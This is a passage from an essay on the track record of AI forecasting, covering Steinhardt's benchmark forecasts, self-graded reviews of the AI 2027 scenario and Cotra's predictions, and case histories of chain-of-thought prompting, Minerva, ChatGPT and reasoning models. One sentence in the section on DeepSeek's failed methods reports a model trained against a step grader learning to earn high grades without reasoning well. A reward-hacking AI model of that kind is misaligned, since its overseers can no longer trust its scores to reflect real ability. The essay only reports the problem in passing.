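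The second half of the saying is harder to test, because hardly anyone recorded a long-run forecast for these technologies that can be checked yet. The saying also does not specify how long the short run is, so its defenders can count any forecast that was too high as short-run and any that was too low as long-run. And people apply the saying to technologies that eventually succeeded, which leaves out cases like nuclear electricity, where those who expected it to become cheap were wrong in the short run and for decades afterwards.

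## Forecasters who graded their own predictions

A score shows how far a forecast missed, but rarely why. A few AI forecasters have published their reasoning along with their numbers and later checked both. Their reviews show what they learned from their mistakes and sometimes whether their next forecast was better. But they chose their own questions, and most also graded their own forecasts.

### Steinhardt's list of possible improvements

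In July 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, who had commissioned the Hypermind contest, made his own forecast of the best score on the MATH benchmark on 30 June 2023. Google's Minerva had just raised the record from 6.9% to 50.3%. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* he listed the reasons for Minerva's success, asked what someone could improve within a year, and estimated how many percentage points each improvement would add.

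Steinhardt had evidence for some of these estimates. Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer. In tests of a smaller version, at least one of 256 attempts was correct on at least 68% of the problems, 25 points above the score from choosing the most common answer. A better way of choosing among attempts could add up to 25 points, and Steinhardt found a gain of 8 easy to imagine. He estimated the gain from a better training recipe by comparing it with the gain from a larger model. Making Minerva 8.7 times larger had added 7 points, and the new recipe was worth about as much as making a model four times larger. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold increase is 64% of an 8.7-fold increase, which gives 4.5 points, and Steinhardt put down 4. His estimate of 5 points for more training on mathematics was a guess.

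A year later the best score was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. Steinhardt went back to his list in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023):

| Possible source of improvement | Estimate in July 2022, in points | Steinhardt's account a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better among many attempts | 8, at most 25 | about 10, but the contest rules excluded it |
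| More training on mathematics | 5 | −1, because GPT-4 had less of it than Minerva |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, at most 10 | 8 |
| Better training recipe | 4, if anyone paid for it | 4 |
| Larger model | about 2, if anyone built one | 5 |
| More general training data | not on the list | 2 |

Without the excluded method, the last column adds up to 18 points. The score actually rose by 19.3, so Steinhardt seems to have made a small error. In 2022 he could easily imagine a gain of 14 points, and his median forecast was 21 if a large company tried to improve the score.

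He had forgotten that developers usually train a larger model on more data as well, which also improves it, and that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. For example, OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4 on 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of extra mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. He rated his reasoning "good but not great".

He estimated the total much better than the parts because his errors offset one another. A new general model, which he had thought might well not appear, supplied 11 of the 18 points, while the improvement at the top of his list supplied none that counted. A list like this can give a good forecast of a score even when its author doesn't know which improvements will happen, as long as several of them could. His list would have been a poor guide for someone deciding which improvement to work on.

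The last column is also partly guesswork. OpenAI disclosed little about how it built GPT-4, and Steinhardt chose the numbers after he knew the total he had to explain. He credits step-by-step reasoning with 8 points because the researchers had trained GPT-4 on its own correct solutions. They did this only to make the solutions easier to read, but a similar technique had raised another model's score on an easier mathematics test from 74% to 82%.

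Steinhardt also estimated the chance of a year with no major advance. He counted six leading language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is 18%. He guessed that major work on mathematics came at a rate of 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two were independent, the chance of a year with neither would be 6%. He doubled it to 12%, because a year without one is probably more likely to lack the other, and because a developer might not test its new model on MATH. Hypermind's entrants in 2021 had needed to reason this way about whether a particular paper would appear in time.

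Steinhardt also made an estimate by extending the trend. MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and at that rate would have reached 85% by June 2023. He expected progress at 60% of that rate, because other benchmarks had slowed after a first big jump, and got 71%. His list also gave 71%, but the agreement is less impressive than it looks because he chose the 60% by judgement. He then raised his median to 73% because the Metaculus crowd was at 74%, which moved his forecast slightly further from the result.

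Steinhardt's MATH forecast was therefore 3.4 points too high, while the unadjusted trend was about 15 points too high and a no-change forecast was 19 too low. On the knowledge test MMLU, his itemised method did no better than a simple trend. His median was 82%, and the result was 86.4%. Adding twelve months of growth at his estimate of the recent trend, 1.2 points a month, to the best score of 67.5% also gives 82%. Itemising was more useful on MATH because most of the trend there came from one jump.

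### Two advances that nobody had combined

For MMLU, Steinhardt also noticed that two published models were good at different things. DeepMind's Chinchilla had the best overall score, but it got only 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Minerva got 75%. Those subjects made up 19 of the 57, so a model as good as the better of the two on every subject would gain

(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

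and score 74.2%. In his words, performance was "in some sense" already there. He still gave only a 65% chance that anyone would combine the two advances within the year, because Chinchilla belonged to DeepMind and Minerva to Google, and somebody would have to train a new model.

A reader of the forecast pointed out that Google's Flan-PaLM scored 75.2% in October 2022, already above both Steinhardt's forecast of 74.2% and the Hypermind crowd's median forecast for June 2023. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, mainly because it was larger, as Steinhardt had expected. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much extra mathematical training like Minerva's contributed.

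An unused combination of this kind is one of the few clues to a coming advance that an outsider can find in published papers. It gives a rough lower limit on what is already possible, but not a date for when the advance will come. Steinhardt reminds readers in his review that obvious gains may go unused because nobody has got around to them. GPT-4 set its record without several public techniques that would probably have raised it further.

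Steinhardt's progress since 2021 is encouraging. That year, he was surprised by a crowd forecast of about 50% on MATH by 2025, which seemed too high to him. In 2022 the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He credits practice in calibration, and notes that most beginners make their 95% intervals too narrow. His MATH forecast for 2024 had almost the same median as the forecast by AI experts in the Persuasion Tournament, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd gave a 7% chance of a result above his 95th percentile and a 15% chance of one above theirs. Two benchmarks in one year are too few to show whether practice made the difference, and he had also put more work into the forecast than into his impressions of the year before.

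### AI 2027 and its pace multiplier

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company automates programming early in 2027 and has AI far beyond human ability by the end of that year. In early 2026, the project checked the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

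Its main measure is a *pace multiplier*. A quantity that changes as fast as in the scenario gets 1, and one that changes half as fast gets 0.5. At 0.5, something due ten months after publication would take twenty. Overall, the authors found that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's final phase runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors pushed this back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect growth in computing and research staff to slow.

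| Quantity | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The figure of 65% of the predicted pace depends on how the predictions are averaged. The authors averaged within each category and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the details. Across all 15 predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. These are higher because seven of the 15 were about computing, which was mostly on schedule. The authors have a reasonable argument for averaging by category, which is that people disagree less about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will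 be able to do with it.

A larger problem was an error in a chart the project had published, whose curve for the growth of the task horizon did not match the model behind the scenario. The horizon at an 80% success rate was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown in the chart, but 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the model, adjusted for METR's new task set. The forecasters reported both figures. The second is a fair test of their model, but 0.66 is the better grade for the public forecast because readers in 2025 could see only the chart.

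Two outside readers who checked the scenario in 2025 reached opposite verdicts. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) found in July that AI agents were already behind, three and a half months into the story. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found the mid-2025 predictions nearly right, citing SWE-bench scores of 80% in August and 82% in late September. When the scenario's authors graded themselves, they used 74.5% for the model credited with 80%, presumably because the higher score came from a set-up with more attempts per problem. The scenario had expected a rise from 72% to 85%. AI had made 19% of that gain on the lower score and 62% on the higher one, so the authors chose the harsher grade here. OpenAI's later audit also suggests that 85% was close to the highest score an honest solver could have reached.

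### The research speed-up

The scenario's later chapters depend on AI speeding up AI research. The authors calculated that this speed-up had grown at only 17% of the predicted pace, the worst grade of all. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this quantity mattered most, and that the 65% mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% came mostly from a change in their estimate of the starting value. They had decided that AI was helping researchers less in early 2025 than they had thought at the time, but they calculated the pace from the old estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scenario had research going 1.30 times as fast as without AI at the start and 1.60 times as fast a year later, and that they now believe the true values were 1.08 and 1.35. Measured from the old 1.30, the speed-up has grown by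 0.05 instead of 0.30, which is 17% of the expected gain. Measured from 1.08, it has grown by 0.27, or 90% of the expected gain.

The authors may have been nearly right about the rate of change but wrong about the starting level. That error would damage their theory less than real growth at 17% would, but it still delays every event that depends on the level. Their defence is also hard to check, because nobody measures the speed-up directly. Lifland calls the figure an educated guess, and the same people estimated the old starting value, the new one and the present value. METR, whose trials are the best outside evidence, had trouble measuring even the effect on ordinary programming.

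Other grades changed within months. The authors first found that the leading company's valuation was growing at 44% of the predicted pace, but by spring Lifland considered it about on schedule. A private company's official valuation changes mainly when it raises money, so the grade depends a lot on when it is given.

### From 65% to 75%

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and found the world moving at 70 to 90% of its pace, with 75% as Kokotajlo's working figure. The increase since the first grading may partly reflect faster progress, but the project had also removed old predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing in late 2025. Removing SWE-bench, one of the slowest items, would have raised the figure, while removing the computing predictions, which had been mostly on schedule, would have lowered it. Because the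 two gradings used different sets of predictions, the change between them is not a clean measure of how much progress sped up.

The biggest miss in the new grading was public concern about AI, which the scenario overestimated, as the AI Digest respondents had in 2025. The authors wonder whether they chose a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent to them than it did a year ago. They may be right, but people look harder for flaws in a measure when its result contradicts their forecast. The authors also count as a miss the scenario's prediction that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened.

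AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later over the course of 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder milestone is the point at which a leading company would sooner lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for programming. Revising in both directions is better than always revising in one, but large revisions also show that the earlier dates had little value.

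Their method has changed too. They used to predict when the automated coder would arrive from the task horizon alone, but they did not know what horizon it would need, or whether any horizon would be enough. In August they added two other methods, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason to be somewhat more confident, though the authors admit that they may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing views. The old model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone. Lifland had moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for mistakes he could not identify, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

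The project also clarified that its dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then, only some of its members had been assuming this. The condition makes the forecasts easier to interpret but harder to prove wrong, because a missed date could always be the result of a government or company holding development back.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Ajeya Cotra entered the AI Digest survey on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists her third out of 421. When she reviewed her answers on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, she found that she had expected too much progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had also greatly underestimated revenue, predicting $17 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together when the actual figure was about $30 billion.

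She had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, but this didn't affect her forecast, because she had multiplied the survey's outdated starting value by a growth factor. With the corrected starting value of $6.4 billion, her factor of 3.8 would have given about $24 billion, still too low but much closer.

Her next revenue forecast shows how hard such a lesson is to apply. Her median prediction for December 2026 was $110 billion, which she described as roughly a fivefold increase, in line with her corrected estimate for 2025. But that is only 3.6 times the $30.5 billion she started from, and a fivefold increase would have been over $150 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed $100 billion in July, so her median will probably be too low again. The result may well fall inside her range, though, because her 80th percentile was $300 billion.

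She predicted that the longest task horizon METR reported at a 50% success rate would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. The best value at the time was just under five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20, and she added a little in case progress had really sped up. Within two months, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours.

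Cotra, who now works at METR, had changed her mind after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. If the horizon doubled every 207 days from there, it would reach 36 hours at the end of December. If it doubled every 89 days, it would reach about 156. Even the slower trend exceeds 24 hours. But METR's 95% confidence interval for the model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and from the lower end the slower trend reaches only 16 hours. Cotra knew this and also looked at individual tasks. Of the 19 that would take a person more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once, but only four reliably.

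She also suspects that the measure stops working at such lengths, because a project that takes months, unlike writing one command, usually consists of smaller pieces that can be divided among several people. She compares such a project to a school test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred half-minute tasks. If AI agents can handle two weeks of work, and other agents can divide up a large project for them, their horizon might suddenly become very long. She doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

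As of early October 2026, METR's highest published value is still "at least 16 hours", which exceeds Cotra's 20th percentile of 15 hours but is too close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure to resolve the forecast. Cotra had anticipated this problem and described the top fifth of her distribution as results too long for METR to measure precisely.

Cotra forecast that the Epoch Capabilities Index would end the year at 169. The best score in January was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so her forecast almost exactly matched the trend. In August, the AI Futures Project used 161 as the current value. At 15 points a year, the index would have ended the year near 167, so her forecast looked slightly too high. It now looks slightly too low, because GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September and the same rate would bring the index to about 172 by the end of the year.

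Cotra's forecasts also included two lists of five tasks, covering the same five areas. She predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to do everything on the easier list and nothing on the harder one. She was about 80% confident about each task, so she expected to be wrong about one on each list. Organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests is on the easier list, and organising a wedding for 100 is on the harder one. Readers can learn more about what AI can do from these pairs than from a benchmark score, but the pairs are harder to grade. Where a direct test is impractical, she plans to rely on the judgement of friends who know the systems well.

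### What 2026 looked like in 2021

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster comes largely from *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In it, he described each year up to 2026 by asking what would most plausibly follow from the year before.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by a reader who had no part in writing the essay, grades 35 predictions from its first three years:

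| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of clearly correct predictions falls from 78% to 50% to 44%. At a horizon of up to about two years, only two of 19 predictions were plainly wrong. This is a very good record for such a detailed story, although the essay attached no probabilities to its predictions and some may have been easy. The AI Futures Project says one passage in *AI 2027* was already true when they published it.

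*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) is an interview in which Kokotajlo goes through his essay. He had expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, and then groups of AI agents that check one another's work. Each step seemed to him the obvious use of the one before. His forecast resembles Steinhardt's list, but it gives a sequence of steps instead of sizes. Kokotajlo thinks getting the years right was partly luck.

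He was wrong about several things outside the models themselves. New chip factories took longer than he expected. He thought companies would produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming, mathematics and web research instead. He had also pictured AI assistants playing video games with their users, and now says a rough calculation would have shown him that this costs a lot and earns little. In these cases he forecast the ability well, but not how people would develop it or what they would pay for.

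The essay was furthest off about propaganda, predicting that AI-driven persuasion and censorship would split the American internet into separate political camps by 2026. Kokotajlo accepts that this did not happen, but adds that bots might have as much influence as he predicted without anyone noticing. That may be true, but it also means that no result could have counted fully against this part of the forecast, which is a good reason to decide beforehand what evidence would count against a prediction.

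Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of the essay, "He got it all right", before listing exceptions. The post's author contributed to *AI 2027*, so this is praise from a colleague.

Readers have also argued about how much foresight the essay required. One found it astonishing but wondered whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found it rather boring. Kokotajlo remembers acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him at the time that it seemed about right. If he remembers correctly, at least a small group of people could foresee the main developments of the next two years. But he was recalling this almost four years later, and acquaintances who thought the essay was silly may have kept quiet. Hypermind's entrants, who were forecasting MATH and MMLU scores in the same weeks, expected far too little progress.

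Kokotajlo says he paid attention to the right things when few others did, and then made fairly basic extrapolations. This is plausible, but the essay is famous because it succeeded. Other people were writing about the future of AI in 2021, and nobody has collected and graded their predictions. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of his ability, because thousands of people knew about it before anyone could know how it would turn out.

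### Does grading improve the next forecast?

The record is mixed. Steinhardt's forecasts improved after his surprise in 2021. Cotra concluded from her review that she had expected too much progress on benchmarks, but if she had lowered her forecasts for 2026 accordingly, her task-horizon forecast would have been even further off. One year's errors are too few and too closely related to show whether a forecaster tends to predict too much progress or too little. Lessons about procedure seem safer, such as checking the date of the starting value, including an "other" category for improvements nobody has thought of, and allowing for the chance that nothing is released.

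The State of AI Report, an annual review that makes predictions for the following twelve months, has a longer self-graded record. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. For the reports from 2018 to 2024, the score was 75% on what companies would do, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on investment and geopolitics. The typical failure was predicting a specific deal that never closed. Like the older forecasts that auditors checked, these predictions came without probabilities, so the percentages are weak evidence of skill.

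Randomized experiments give much stronger evidence than any self-review that people can learn to forecast, because participants are assigned to training at random. Barbara Mellers and her colleagues in the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, randomly assigned some participants to a short course in probabilistic reasoning. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average different estimates. Those who took the course were modestly more accurate than those who did not. The experiment did not test whether grading one's own past forecasts has the same effect.

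The questions in that project were mostly about politics and economics and usually resolved within a year, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit carries over to AI. Training in probability should help with intervals that are too narrow, which were a large part of the problem in 2021. It cannot make up for not knowing that Minerva exists or that a revenue figure is four months old. The superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament had plenty of practice and did worse on AI than the domain experts. Feedback in this field is also slower and less informative, since a forecaster who makes one set of predictions each January gets results only once a year, often from several benchmarks that all moved because of the same new model.

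## Case histories of AI advances that later looked obvious

Grading old predictions misses advances that nobody predicted. To study those, one has to start from the advance and look for what people had published a year or two before it. Hindsight makes such histories unreliable, so it helps to ask the same questions about every case: who had already proposed the idea, who had tried it and failed, and what was still missing. It also helps to consider predictions of the idea, its timing and its effect separately, because someone may foresee that people will try an idea without knowing when it will work, or foresee both and still badly misjudge how much difference it will make.

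### Asking a model to write out its steps

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer a long multiplication immediately, it must do the whole problem within that limit, and it usually gets the answer wrong. If it writes down intermediate results first, it can do more computation with each token and use the results it has already written.

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) called the space for these intermediate results a scratchpad. Given four worked examples of evaluating a polynomial, a Google model solved 20.1% of new problems with a scratchpad and 8.8% without one. A few weeks later, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that the intermediate steps could be written in ordinary English. They put eight word problems with written-out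 solutions at the top of the prompt, and the model imitated the solutions. Google's largest model, PaLM, solved about 57% of a set of school-level word problems this way, compared with 18% when the examples gave only the answers.

Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* gives a simple model of why writing out the steps helps. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the whole solution succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. Writing the steps out makes each one easier, and a modest gain per step becomes a large gain overall. Raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% raises that of a five-step solution from 59% to 95%. A weak model benefits little, because at 50% per step, a five-step solution succeeds only 3% of the time.

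Hobbyists had been prompting GPT-3 to work step by step since July 2020. According to Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who catalogued early uses of GPT-3, players of a text adventure game that ran on the model found it could do arithmetic if they staged a dialogue in which a character worked step by step. Zachary Robertson, in *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, led GPT-3 through a conversation until it could add up a list, with one copy picking out the next number and another keeping the running total. He called the idea "un-original". Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, credited him and a Twitter user, and published their own prompts for making the model break a problem into parts, eleven months before the chain-of-thought paper. Researchers had been training models to explain their solutions to word problems since 2017.

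Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the chain-of-thought paper came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, so a model already in public use had been much more capable than people thought. But some users had noticed within about two months. The rest of the delay was the time researchers took to measure the gain on standard benchmarks.

Someone who tested step-by-step reasoning in a slightly different way could easily have dropped it. Wei and colleagues found that it helped only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored worse than when they answered directly. Nye and colleagues taught a model to predict what short programs would do, using 374 training problems. The version that wrote out its steps in a scratchpad got 5% of the test problems right, while the version that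 answered directly got 10%. The scratchpad version pulled ahead, 17% to 5%, only after they added about 17,000 programs that a model had written. Robertson nearly gave up several times, and one of his readers tried similar prompts and got less impressive results. Another reader suspected that the human's own effort accounts for much of the success of such demonstrations.

Wei and colleagues tested three variants of chain-of-thought prompting that sound almost as promising. The model wrote only an equation before answering, or a row of dots to give it more computation, or its reasoning after the answer. The equation helped on problems of one or two steps but not much on harder ones, and the other two variants did about as well as answering directly. A forecaster who had read only descriptions of the four methods could hardly have been sure which would work best.

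Rival techniques are harder to count. *The Prompt Report* (2024) catalogues dozens of ways to prompt a model, including asking for a plan first, splitting a problem among several calls, and having the model write a program that computes the answer. But many of them build on writing out steps, so they share that method's success and can't be counted as independent failures.

### Minerva

Google's Minerva raised the record on the MATH benchmark from about 7% to 50.3% in June 2022, far above the crowd forecast on Hypermind. According to *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), Google trained PaLM further on mathematical text, prompted it to write out its steps, had it attempt each problem 64 times, and took the most common answer.

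Voting works because there are usually far more ways to get a problem wrong than to get it right. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer in 30% of its attempts and spreads the other 70% evenly over ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets about 7% of the votes, so the correct one nearly always wins. If a single wrong answer attracts 35% of the attempts, however, voting usually picks that answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) still uses a vote over 16 answers as the baseline that newer methods have to beat.

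| Minerva version | One answer | With voting |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 540 billion parameters | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Even the smallest version doubled the old record with one answer per problem, and with voting among several answers it scored twice the crowd's central forecast of 12.7%. A volunteer group had trained a model of nearly that size by mid-2021. So reaching 50% required a very large model, but a smaller one could probably have scored high enough to surprise the crowd.

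The record of failed attempts suggests that Minerva's result was not foreseeable a year ahead. Steinhardt and the other researchers who introduced MATH in March 2021 had already trained models on extra mathematical text, and they reported that making a model write out a solution before answering lowered its accuracy. Their models were much smaller than PaLM. A careful reader in June 2021 would therefore have found a published test of two of Minerva's main ingredients, with a discouraging result. Voting over a language model's written solutions was first published in March 2022, and Google announced PaLM in April. Anyone following the field could then have listed all the ingredients, but that was less than three months before Minerva.

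Some details were still uncertain then. A natural alternative to voting was to choose the solution to which the model gave the highest probability. The Google team compared the two and found that voting worked much better.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Two months later it had 100 million monthly users, according to an analyst's estimate widely quoted at the time. The model belonged to a family that OpenAI had finished training in early 2022, and software developers had been paying to use closely related models for months before the release. OpenAI had also published its method for making a model follow instructions, which relies on people rating the model's answers. Google had demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021.

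Companies had also released chatbots to the public before. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day of its launch in 2016, after users taught it to post abuse. Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, and few people cared. A forecaster relying on such launches would have expected another chatbot soon but given it little chance of becoming famous.

The computational neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, wrote in 2023 that something was happening "that was not expected even a few years ago". The fluency of the language astonished him, but GPT-3's users had been seeing it since 2020. The new development in November 2022 was free public access through ChatGPT, which required no technical breakthrough.

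Gloor, in *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, lists the "chat-gpt moment" among several developments he feels he could have foreseen, though he acknowledges that this may be hindsight bias. He thinks people forecast a narrow quantity well but forget that the world will react to it, so the future they predict is inconsistent. During the Covid pandemic, for example, he pictured hospitals filling up while people without a lockdown kept eating in restaurants. Similarly, people pictured AI programs as capable as ChatGPT causing no public stir. Gloor suggests writing out scenarios in detail because the mismatch is easier to notice in a story than in a growth rate. He thinks a ChatGPT moment became foreseeable, at least as a possibility, sometime between GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020).

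This is a sensible check, but a forecaster can't use it to estimate how strong the reaction will be. The AI Digest respondents and *AI 2027* both allowed for growing public concern, and both overestimated it.

Gloor also says he knows of nobody who had described a future in which companies gradually release ever more capable AI and connect it to the internet for profit. One reader replied with publications from 2015 and 2018 that discussed this financial incentive, and another joked that the author had hidden the idea in chapter 22 of a book. A proposal that hardly anyone read shows only that someone could have had the idea.

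### Reasoning models

Reasoning models reason privately at length before they answer, and developers train them to do this well by *reinforcement learning*. As Wiblin describes it in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, and training reinforces whatever the model did in the attempts that succeeded. Nobody has to write out worked solutions, which had been the expensive part of earlier training.

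OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, a preview of o1, in September 2024. The company also reported that the full version, not yet released, scored 74% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad with a single attempt and 83% by voting over 64 attempts, compared with 13% for its standard model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 and described how it had made the model. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions, and its score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71%. By May 2026, one of OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning models had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

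The idea of using reinforcement learning to improve a model's written reasoning was almost three years old when o1 appeared. Nye and colleagues had ended their 2021 scratchpad paper by proposing it as a "clear next step", with a reward for correct answers. In an essay the same year, Kokotajlo predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering. In March 2022, a method called STaR trained a model on its own written solutions, keeping only those that led to the right answer. Gwern's page describes training on a model's own written steps as standard practice by 2023. Late that year, according to the website Neuron Makers, reporters heard of a secret OpenAI project, Q*, that some employees considered a leap in reasoning.

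However, Nye and colleagues wanted the reward to shrink as the model used more tokens, which encourages short working. This was an important mistake, because DeepSeek's model improved as its working grew longer, often to thousands of tokens. Nye and colleagues' model could write only 512 tokens, and they said the technique might need longer context windows to reach its full potential. Reinforcement learning also needed a strong starting model, which was missing in 2021, because it can only reinforce successes that the model already sometimes achieves.

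Early results from reinforcement learning gave little indication of how large its effect would be. In February 2024 DeepSeek used it on a small model specialized for mathematics, and the model's score on the MATH benchmark rose from about 47% to 52%. A forecaster who extrapolated from that result would have expected a useful gain of a few points. Eleven months later, DeepSeek used the same learning algorithm on a far larger model, and its score on a harder test rose by 55 points.

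The wider effect of reasoning models is still uncertain. Wiblin credits them with speeding up the rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1 came out. Such dates are imprecise, so both may be right. Wiblin recalls that by October 2025 many people were disappointed that the new ability had not carried over to other kinds of work as well as they had hoped.

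### Ideas that looked just as natural

These four cases were chosen because they succeeded, so they can't show how often such ideas succeed. Estimating that would require including other ideas that informed people found equally convincing at the time, whether or not they worked.

**Autonomous agents** such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI became a craze in spring 2023. They ran GPT-4 in a loop in which it wrote a plan, carried out a step, looked at the result and decided what to do next. Within weeks, Auto-GPT was one of the most popular projects on GitHub, but most users found that it strayed from the task, repeated itself or got stuck. *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay from Second Thoughts, gives a reason to have expected this. AI was matching people only on tasks that could be done in a few minutes in a single pass, so success on many of them was weak evidence about long projects that need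 revision. By Gwern's formula, a 50-step job succeeds 36% of the time if each step succeeds 98% of the time.

According to Wiblin, AI agents were still too unreliable to use in October 2025. Two months later, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, programmers were giving them substantial projects. The best explanation he found was that more data, computing and reinforcement learning had made errors at each step rare enough for agents to complete long tasks. Raising the success rate per step from 98% to 99.5% increases the chance of completing a 50-step job from 36% to 78%. His evidence is mostly testimony from enthusiastic users, but the change was abrupt, and few of them had predicted it in October.

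**Larger pre-training** looked like an even safer bet. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. Each much larger model since GPT-2 had been clearly better than the last. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model so far. It improved on GPT-4o, scoring 37% on the Olympiad qualifying exam compared with 9%. But a smaller reasoning model scored 87%, and GPT-4.5 cost developers 30 times as much as GPT-4o for each token it read. OpenAI stopped offering it to developers that July. It was right to forecast that a larger model would be better, but mostly wrong to expect people to pay for the difference. Later models combine more pre-training with more reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

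DeepSeek's R1 paper lists two methods as unsuccessful, grading every step and searching a tree of steps. Grading every step means training a second model to judge each line of a solution, so that the first model is rewarded for good reasoning as well as for the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step, to judge whether one was correct, and to keep the first model from earning high grades without reasoning well. Tree search, which had worked very well for the board game Go, explores several continuations at each point and pursues the most promising. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough judge of partial solutions.

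Many outsiders had reasonably guessed that o1 used one or both of these methods. OpenAI had shown in 2023 that a step grader was good at choosing among finished solutions, and in July 2024 Google DeepMind had used search to reach silver-medal level at the Olympiad, with proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. DeepSeek warned that its failures did not show that the methods could never work. In November 2025 it released a model for mathematics trained with a grader of whole written proofs, and reported gold-level results.

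| Idea | Within two years | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agents (2023) | Too unreliable for most work | In wide use by programmers from December 2025 |
| Much larger pre-training (GPT-4.5, 2025) | Better, but not worth the price | Still part of stronger models, its share unknown |
| Grading every step | DeepSeek gave it up | A grader of whole proofs worked in 2025 |
| Tree search over ordinary text | DeepSeek gave it up | Formal proofs remain the clearest success |

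A March 2023 forecast that AI agents would succeed within 24 months would have been wrong, but one that allowed 36 months would have been right. Self-driving cars also arrived later than forecast, after a longer delay. Second Thoughts attributes such delays to problems that engineers can discover only gradually. For example, they can't learn what problems wet concrete and traffic cones cause until their cars can stay in a lane.

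Four successes and four disappointments do not imply that a promising idea has an even chance of success, because all eight cases are famous and most research ideas that fail go unnoticed. A fair estimate would require a list of promising ideas made before their outcomes were known.

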